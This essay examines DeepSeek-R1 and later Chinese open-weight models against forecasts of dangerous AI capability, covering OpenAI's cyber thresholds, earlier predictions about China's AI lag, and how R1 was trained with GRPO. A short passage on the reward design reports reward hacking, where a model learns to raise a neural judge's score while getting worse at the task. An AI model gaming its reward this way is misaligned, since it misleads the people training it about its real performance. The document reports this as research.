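# DeepSeek-R1 and later Chinese open-weight models as tests of AI forecasts built around US laboratories

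## What a forecast of dangerous AI capability has to count

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, which is a program that learns to write text from vast amounts of existing text. DeepSeek trained it as a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. This helps most with mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, had first shown such a model about four months earlier. R1 came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, have since released many downloadable models.

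These releases matter for forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do serious damage, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer networks. Companies, governments and independent researchers have tried to make such forecasts since about 2023, and much of their evidence came from a handful of US developers. Whether that was a sensible shortcut depends on which of two dates the forecaster wants to predict.

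### One threshold, two dates

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which someone judges a model to add serious risk. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names such thresholds and sets out what the developer will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels for cyberattack.

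A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can mount. It could do this by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also wants them in place during development.

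Neither definition contains a number, so someone has to judge whether a model meets it. Elsewhere OpenAI has used a test for High cyber capability that may differ from this one, describing it as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions.

The first crossing date is the date on which any model first reaches a threshold. For High in cyber, the natural candidate is 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was the company's first model to hit High (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the report on tests and risks that OpenAI published with the model, states more cautiously that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it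 could not rule that out.

The date when a model first reached the Critical level is similarly unclear. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and had turned them into working attacks. Anyone forecasting the date of a first crossing therefore has to decide beforehand whether to count the developer's suspicion, its formal finding or the release.

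The open-weight crossing date is the date on which people can first download a model that reaches the threshold. It can't come before the first crossing date, which counts any model that reaches the threshold. The gap between the two dates is the time it takes a developer willing to publish to reach the threshold after the first crossing, plus the time it then takes to publish. Publication can be quick. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the download for 27 July at the latest. But if every developer that reaches the threshold keeps its model private, there will be no open-weight crossing date.

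A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, shows how one might try to estimate the open-weight crossing date for High. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 short tasks in hacking and related skills. If GPT-5.3-Codex really was High and the short tasks measure the relevant capability, the open-weight crossing date is June 2026, four months after the first crossing date.

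Both assumptions are open to doubt. OpenAI was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex. When AISI tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to sustain a long attack without help, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which the US company Anthropic had released the previous November. The simulated networks seem closer to the "whole operation" half of OpenAI's definition, and the short tasks closer to the half about finding and exploiting flaws. AISI did not rate GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's threshold, and its results do not show which half should determine whether a model meets it.

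### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold much of what it has learned. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes them as dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict and then generate text. US companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface without ever receiving the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model.

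James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford whom Krywko interviewed, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. He says an open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how it was made, whereas a developer can publish a model's weights and disclose little about the data or training.

A forecast of danger has to account for how much control the developer has after release. OpenAI's plans for Astra show some of what a company can do while it holds the weights. OpenAI opened the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. It runs classifiers (smaller models that screen for abuse) over what users ask and what Astra does, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and can halt a task midway. All of these measures depend on requests passing through systems that OpenAI controls.

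The safeguards a developer runs on its own servers don't carry over to a copy on someone else's machine. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training. Developers also can't recall the copies, so if a new misuse comes to light a month after release, they can only warn people, whereas a company that kept its model private could patch or withdraw it. AISI calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible, though it also lists real benefits: users can keep their data to themselves, nobody can withdraw a model they rely on, and some safety research needs access to the weights.

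AISI treats the interval between the two dates as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best private models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A forecaster who gives only the first date tells defenders when to start this work but not how long they have.

Disaster would not necessarily follow as soon as people could download a dangerous model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people would use it through a commercial host, which could impose its own controls. AISI's simulated networks also lack the active defenders that a real intruder would face. Private models carry risk too. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving other layers of protection to stop the rest. After the open-weight crossing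 date, developers can no longer reduce the risk by controlling access, but the date does not show how much harm will follow.

### Comparing models on one scale

Forecasters need a common measure to judge how close one developer is to another. Single tests work poorly because strong models soon score near 100% on them. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI uses 41 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems).

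The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Epoch gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

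The index measures general ability, so a value of 150 does not show whether a model is High in cyber (Epoch has a separate index for that field). Its values shift a little as new results come in. Developers can also tune a model to do well on known benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models. If so, the index would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

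### Why forecasts came to rest on a few US companies

The frontier is the highest capability shown by any model publicly known at a given date. US companies held it at the end of 2024, and a survey from that winter shows how naturally forecasters built their forecasts around those companies. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the coming year from 421 people and closed on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. The organisers listed the best scores to date as starting points. On tests of AI research, computer use and mathematics, every one of those scores came from a system built on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

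Those benchmark questions were about the best score by any system. The questions about danger were much narrower, covering only whether a model would be "reported by OpenAI" as reaching a given level of risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion or autonomous action. A question on revenue, which also appears on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

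The narrow wording made sense because a forecasting question needs a source that can settle it, and OpenAI published graded risk levels for its models. But it also made the questions depend on OpenAI's framework, which the company revised in April 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and redefined the category for biological and chemical weapons, so Binksmith and colleagues could no longer settle either question. The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy had already resolved as "yes" based on OpenAI's reports. A DeepSeek model, however dangerous, could not have settled any of the four questions.

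Independent evaluation, the testing of a model by a body other than its developer, also focused mainly on US models. METR, a US research organisation, supplied the survey's figures on AI research from its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. The US government's AI Safety Institute had tested o1 on a set of 40 hacking exercises, where it scored 45%. The survey's organisers did not know this and told respondents that the record was 35%, so even results for US models were slow to spread. Britain's AISI had tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, but it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail them only in mid-2026. This has since begun to change. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, and CAISI (2026) reported that it was significantly below the newest frontier models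 in cyber ability.

Looking mainly at US companies has worked tolerably well so far for forecasting the first crossing date, since both of the cyber crossings described above involve OpenAI models. It is a poor guide to the open-weight crossing date. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models, and Meta did much to popularise the practice with its Llama models in 2023, but Krywko observes that OpenAI and Google reserve their most capable systems for controlled services. When AISI looked for the most cyber-capable open-weight model in mid-2026, it chose one from Zhipu.

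### The Chinese developers and the assumptions they test

Four Chinese developers made most of the models at issue. In July 2023, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, before R1. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is younger and less well funded than the largest US developers. Zhipu, a Beijing company that now uses the name Z.ai, makes the GLM models.

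A forecaster could ignore all four and still correctly predict when open-weight models would cross the threshold, if some or all of the following assumptions held.

- The leading companies' methods would stay secret, or others would need a long time to rediscover them.
- Developers with fewer advanced chips could not keep up, because capability depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. US export controls have restricted Chinese access to such chips since 2022. Reasoning models already complicate this assumption, since OpenAI credits them with new capabilities that need less additional training than before.
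- Followers could advance only by copying, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and so would always depend on the leaders.
- Companies that came near the frontier would keep their weights private.
- The lag, meaning the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it, would stay long enough for defenders to prepare.
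- System cards and independent evaluations of US models would give enough evidence to tell when any developer's model had become dangerous.

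## What was predicted about Chinese AI before January 2025

Several of the assumptions listed above appeared in print before R1, usually as flat statements about how far behind China was. After R1 came out, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, collected a handful of these statements in a post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, and complained that the community had not acknowledged them, even though it prides itself on learning from failed predictions. The list is a useful starting point but not a representative sample of earlier predictions, because the user chose the statements because they had turned out to be wrong.

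The bluntest claim on the list came from Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, who had said on a podcast about two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A user called Eva_B had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the US" on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work). The list also names Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder. Another user understood him to have claimed that the Chinese Communist Party would prefer narrow AI, which it could control, to general AI. The author linked to a longer post called *China-AI forecasts* and said in the discussion that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern should recant too.

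Forecasters made several claims about Chinese AI, and R1 bears on each differently. Some thought China had too few chips, some that it could only follow US labs, and some that its government did not want AGI. Forecasters also tended to assume that Chinese companies would not publish their best weights.

### Too few chips

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made the fullest case for a large US lead in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* article written to persuade US lawmakers that they could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. They pointed out that Chinese factories could only make chips several generations behind the best. Of the Chinese language models they had studied, 17 used chips from the US company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have been trained with much less computing power than good practice called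 for.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave a similar reason. By May 2024 he was saying that the US was two to three years ahead of China, citing China's shortage of chips and the effect of sanctions, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He told Bloomberg that such a lead was "an eternity" in his world, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

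Others doubted that export controls would work so well. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* (2023) listed the controls and domestic censorship as serious obstacles, but warned that US policy might strengthen Chinese companies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, and he thought that was good enough. He estimated that Huawei's AI chip gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of its Nvidia equivalent. He expected electricity to limit the largest training projects more than chips would, and China had built roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the US has in total.

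Forecasters were right that Chinese developers had less computing power, but they were wrong to infer a gap of several years from the shortage of chips. Chinese developers still complain about the shortage. At a summit held after R1, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called it their most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

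### Following at a distance

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article with two others. He had argued since at least 2019 that people exaggerated China's AI abilities, as *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported. He based his later estimates on *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which reviewed 26 large Chinese models.

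Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (June 2023), explained why he expected the Chinese companies to keep following. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were free to explore, while the best Chinese laboratories, at Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet commercial targets. It made sense for the Chinese laboratories to invest in something like GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Ding had also found no Chinese paper on training a large language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. OpenAI had used this method in developing ChatGPT from GPT-3. He suspected that it required know-how that engineers could not get from OpenAI's paper alone.

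Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. They gave examples of disappointing Chinese models. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. The search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with only recorded demonstrations.

The LessWrong post had linked to a much broader argument, Nathan Barnard's *China-AI forecasts* (2024). Barnard thought it "very unlikely" that China would meaningfully challenge US and allied companies in the race for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. He argued from economic history that a poor country can grow by adopting other countries' technology, but to become rich it has to work at or near the frontier itself, which usually requires the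 rule of law. Of 53 rich countries and territories (leaving out oil states and microstates), he counted only two that were not democracies, and none without the rule of law. One commenter replied that national averages were misleading because China's technology industry is concentrated in coastal provinces with 480 million people and an average income near the threshold for a rich country.

Gwern's version, from November 2024, was more favorable to Chinese science. Larks (2024) reposted it almost in full in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Drawing on remarks by the physicist Steve Hsu, Gwern described a scientific culture that avoided daring research but did superb follow-up work once someone else had shown what was possible. On this view, China would let the Americans take the risks, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply.

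Many of these writers, and others, estimated the size of the gap. Epoch AI's estimate, which TIME reported in late 2024, covered open-weight models from any country, but it comes closest to measuring the lag that matters for the open-weight crossing date.

| When | Who | Gap | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Ding | 1.5 to 2 years | GPT-3 and Chinese models of similar ability |
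| 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | at least 2 or 3 years | the best US and Chinese language models, according to Chinese researchers |
| by May 2024 | Schmidt, in Analytics India Magazine | 2 to 3 years | US and Chinese AI in general |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | over a year | GPT-4 and the Chinese model Yi-Large |
| late 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | about a year | the best closed and the best open-weight models |
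| November 2024 | Gwern, in Larks | 1 year, 2 at most | the dates on which the US and China would reach AGI |

Ding's figure was a fair measurement of the past, but people went wrong when they assumed that gaps of that size would continue. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if Chinese models had been at least two years behind the best US ones that year, no Chinese company would have matched it before March 2025. Yet by June 2024, seven months before R1, Aschenbrenner could point to Yi-Large, which seemed to be in GPT-4's class on a ranking based on users' votes. Such votes are a rough measure of ability, but this was a sign that "years, not months", as Toner and colleagues had put it, was too pessimistic about China.

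DeepSeek's lag was well under two years by two measures. R1 arrived about four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, and IFP, a US think tank, used a broader comparison to place DeepSeek about eight months behind the state of the art.

The claim that China follows was also partly right, because R1 did follow a US model, though much more closely than most of these writers expected. DeepSeek also did more than copy. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, crediting the company with real innovations in engineering efficiency in V3, the model on which it built R1. R1 counts against Barnard's forecast too, but that forecast is harder to judge because nobody has yet built transformative AI.

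### What Beijing wanted

Gwern also thought that China was not racing at all. He wrote that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project, and that nobody there would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic backing from top leaders, who were more worried about chips, Taiwan and an ageing population. A commenter under *China-AI forecasts* similarly thought that Chinese technology companies and officials considered AGI far-fetched.

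Gwern had relied on Hsu, but Hsu disagreed with this account of his views. A user called 1a3orn looked up the transcript, in which Hsu described national plans to build data centres and a general confidence that China would not fall far behind. Hsu then joined the discussion to say that government and industry were planning together to "stay at the frontier". This exchange took place two months before R1 was released.

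R1's release can't show what the Chinese government wants. The LessWrong author cited the official goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but a government can pursue that goal without trying to build AGI. One of the people accused, a user called Garrison, proposed a better test. He would count a government as racing if it did something dramatic, such as gathering large amounts of computing power into projects it owned or had commissioned. A private company releasing a model does not meet that standard, so the claim about Beijing could not be tested in January 2025.

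But the claim failed to predict what Chinese companies would do. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that the company had taken no outside funding. They also translated notes from a closed meeting, held six days after R1's release, where Chinese researchers and investors described DeepSeek as heading for AGI and giving little priority to making money. Ding's argument about commercial targets applied to Alibaba and Tencent, but DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund, so it could ignore such targets and pursue AGI whether or not Beijing shared that goal.

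### Who would publish

It is hard to find anyone who wrote before R1 that Chinese companies would keep their best weights private. People mostly revealed this assumption by what they left out. In June 2023, while discussing how AI spreads through an economy, Ding said that open-source techniques "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". That same month, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, released an open-source language model called Aquila. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* described Aquila as part of a trend.

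As TIME reported it, Epoch AI's study of open models contained no sign of the Chinese models that followed either. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about 16 months to match the original GPT-4, and TIME looked ahead to Meta's next model, Llama 4. Schmidt had meanwhile told the US Senate in a written statement that advocates of closed models expected them to surpass open ones within two to three years.

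Aschenbrenner came closest to an explicit forecast. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he treated the US companies' algorithmic secrets as crucial to national security and feared that China would steal them. Edison (2026) reads the series as predicting that open-source models would fade while private algorithms gave the US a lasting advantage. Edison marks this prediction as wrong, though the grading relies heavily on an AI model's research. A commenter called the prediction wrong, but not clearly so, since the best models have stayed private, and Edison admitted that the margin was not huge.

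R1's release refuted the prediction that Chinese companies would hold back their strongest models, but few people had made that prediction.

### Those who expected a close race

Schmidt had earlier thought the US lead was less secure. In 2017 he expected it to last another five years, after which China would catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). USNI News' *U.S. Holds Slim Edge over China in Artificial Intelligence* reports that he later told Congress, as chairman of a national commission on AI, that the lead was only one to two years. In a report on whether China was beating the US to AI supremacy, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison stressed China's growing strength in research. An article in China Leadership Monitor criticised the report for giving too much weight to innovation.

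By May 2024 Schmidt had changed his estimate of the US lead to two or three years, but that November he said in a talk at Harvard that the US was falling behind. Mao and Patel (2024) covered the talk in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*. He explained that he and others had known they could not contain software but had hoped to hold China back by restricting hardware, and that "it worked for a while". In a Bloomberg interview that seems to date from about the same time, he said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him naming Qwen among the Chinese models that had changed his mind.

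Schmidt deserves credit for noticing the change two months before R1 came out, but he overstated it. Second Thoughts reported an early consensus that R1 was mostly a little weaker than o1. Over seven years, Schmidt had described the US as five years from losing its lead, then one to two years ahead, then two to three years ahead, and then behind, so forecasters who relied on him would have got different answers from different talks.

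Aschenbrenner also thought China could compete, but only if its government recognised the importance of AGI and mobilised, and if US laboratories failed to stop it from stealing their algorithms. Otherwise, he expected Western companies to stay well ahead. He was right that China could compete, but he expected it to do so through a state campaign of building and espionage rather than through a small company that published its work.

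An anonymous commenter under *China-AI forecasts* expected China to have AGI within about a year of the US, even without stealing any weights, and within two to four years if it somehow lacked the key ideas as well. They could not see how anyone would keep those ideas secret for long. They also argued that the leading US company would use only a small part of the country's computing power to train its AGI, so China could manage a comparable training run by pooling its chips, even with a tenth as much computing power in total. No one can score this forecast until someone builds AGI, but its reasoning about secrets and chips fits R1 better than most of what the experts wrote.

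### What people could have seen before R1

In June 2024, Triolo and Schaefer wrote in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* that China clearly had the most developers of language models, apart from the large US technology companies and a few developers in Canada and France. DeepSeek had released V2, a downloadable model, the month before. At the closed meeting after R1, participants said that V2 had already met most users' needs.

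DeepSeek's work on reasoning models was also public before January 2025. According to the Second Thoughts article, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said the company's 2024 papers showed it working on reasoning through reinforcement learning, the method it would use for R1. In November 2024, DeepSeek let people try an early version, R1-Lite-Preview. Alibaba released a downloadable preview of a reasoning model, QwQ, the same month. Both appeared within about eleven weeks of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

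V3 followed in December. It became the strongest open-weight model and reportedly cost very little to train, but it drew little notice outside the field because attention had moved to reasoning models. Its general ability was also not especially close to the frontier. On the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 9.8 months after that model came out, the widest gap in the series. Epoch AI's estimate of a year would have seemed about right to anyone who looked only at V3.

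The earlier previews were the better clue. By the end of December 2024, DeepSeek had a strong base model, a working reasoning model and a record of publishing weights. Public information was enough to expect a downloadable reasoning model from DeepSeek within months, though predicting that it would come so close to o1 would have been bold.

Few people were following Chinese AI developers before January 2025. Schneider and colleagues write that even China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. In an article translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, a Chinese writer recalls that international research and media mostly compared US companies with one another. The survey of AI forecasts described earlier followed the same pattern in its questions about danger and revenue.

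### Failed forecasts and inattention

Most people who replied on LessWrong tried to show that nobody had been very wrong. Garrison argued that V3 and R1 were impressive but had not advanced the frontier, except perhaps in what a model could do for its cost. He was right, and his point is a good defence of predictions that US companies would stay ahead. It does not defend forecasts of the open-weight crossing date, because R1 brought the best downloadable model unusually close to the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, a later study of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

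Some people suggested that China could not follow quickly. Toner and colleagues wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". When the commenter under *China-AI forecasts* proposed a lag of about a year, two others could not see how China would manage that without US chips or theft. Gwern expected China to follow, but thought it would take a year or two.

Leahy argued that his remark had been true when he made it, because the only companies pushing towards AGI at the time were American. He said that blaming him later was like blaming someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession. His defence is fair but limited, because people plan around statements like his, and someone planning in 2006 would have wanted to know about the recession in 2008.

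Few people attached probabilities to their views on Chinese AI, so there are few forecasts to grade. Julian Hazell was an exception. In *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* (2023), he was 60% confident that people overhyped China as an AI superpower, partly because its research in the most important areas was less impressive than the headlines suggested. He was also 70% confident that the US was "much more likely" than China to create transformative AI first. R1 does not settle either claim, and a reader pointed out that the second would have been clearer as a probability that the US would get there first.

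The forecasts therefore did fail, but fairly narrowly. Toner and colleagues, Schmidt (until late 2024) and others gave the US a lead of two years or more, and they were wrong about the pace of Chinese progress. Hardly anyone had made a forecast about the publication of weights. Even people in China were surprised that DeepSeek was the company to do it, and inattention explains that surprise more than bad reasoning does.

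One LessWrong user excused this by writing that, before V3, the best anyone could have done was to predict that some Chinese laboratory would appear from nowhere and do something great, which seemed "awfully vague". But even a vague forecast would have been useful for predicting the open-weight crossing date, since it does not matter which company publishes the model.

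## How DeepSeek-R1 reproduced a reasoning model

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released R1's weights 130 days later, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The short gap suggests that keeping a training method unpublished does not stop other developers from catching up quickly.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, revealed the general approach. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Here the attempts were the model's chains of thought (its written working). OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when it got stuck. Two charts showed that its score on a mathematics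 exam rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

The post did not explain how OpenAI rewarded the chains, which algorithm it used or what questions it trained on. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought, apart from a few examples, and gave users a summary instead. Its reasons included "competitive advantage" and wanting to be able to monitor the chains for signs that a model was manipulating people.

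*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filled in most of these gaps, at least for DeepSeek's own model. The first version came out with the weights in January, and a longer, peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September.

### The base model and the rewards

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of V3 that can continue a piece of text but has had no training as an assistant. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually fine-tune a base model next, training it further on a smaller set of good example answers.

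Guo and colleagues skipped that step in their main experiment. They suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover, so they applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base and called the result R1-Zero. The model received questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and was told to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags.

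Simple rules then produced two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions, and tested the model's code for programming problems. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, so a flawed chain that happened to reach the right answer received the same accuracy reward as a careful one.

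Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. Writing is harder to score because people disagree about what makes it good. Even within mathematics, Guo and colleagues left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They also chose not to train a second neural network to judge the answers, because models in long training runs tend to learn to get higher scores from such a judge without doing the task better, a problem known as reward hacking. When they did use a neural judge of helpfulness in a later experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

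### How GRPO turns rewards into training

The algorithm that used these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers had already published it in 2024, in a paper on an earlier model called DeepSeekMath. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 for R1-Zero), and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The comparison gives every answer a number called its advantage:

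A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. (If all 16 follow the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

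Training then makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. It does so by adjusting the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all the answers:

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

In this formula, q is the probability the current model gives an answer, divided by the probability the model gave it when writing it. Training pushes q above 1 for an answer with an advantage of +1.73 and below 1 for an answer with −0.58. Once q has moved a distance set by ε, the clip removes the incentive to push it further, so that one batch of answers can't change the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

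The advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model at that moment. If only one answer in 16 is correct, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice as much as in the example above. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because it enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers get the same reward.

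Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and more common algorithm, needs a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and prediction is especially hard with long chains of thought because the model may later discard what it has written so far. GRPO does not use this second network. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, says that comparing answers within the group keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are rare.

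The evidence that GRPO was essential to DeepSeek-R1's success is weak. When Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did much worse at its usual setting but nearly as well once they had tuned it. GRPO saved them memory and tuning, which matters to a company with few chips, but another developer could probably have reached a similar result without it.

### What R1-Zero learned

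DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students with 15 questions that each have a numerical answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 papers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. The average human entrant answers well under half of the questions correctly.

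The model also began to write much longer chains of thought, although it was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its algebra and started again, and they present such behaviour as something the model developed on its own.

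That description may be misleading. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after about step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the apparent change in the model's reasoning may reflect the extra room. V3-Base's training data also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits the base model already had in weak form.

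The researchers' earlier failures support this reading. They first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which fell into repetition and made no meaningful progress on AIME. The method worked only when they moved to models with 32 billion or more parameters. A developer who knew the whole method but had only a weak base model would have gained little from it.

### From R1-Zero to R1

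R1-Zero was a poor product because it handled ordinary requests badly and its reasoning was hard to read, sometimes switching between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, again starting from V3-Base.

1. Cold-start data. The researchers had R1-Zero write several chains of thought for each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style. Fine-tuning on this small set gave the model a readable way of reasoning.
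2. Reinforcement learning. This stage followed the R1-Zero method, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at some tasks, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the output easier to read.
3. Rejection sampling and fine-tuning. The model wrote several answers to each of a large set of problems, and the researchers discarded the wrong ones. This left about 600,000 examples of reasoning. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar work, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
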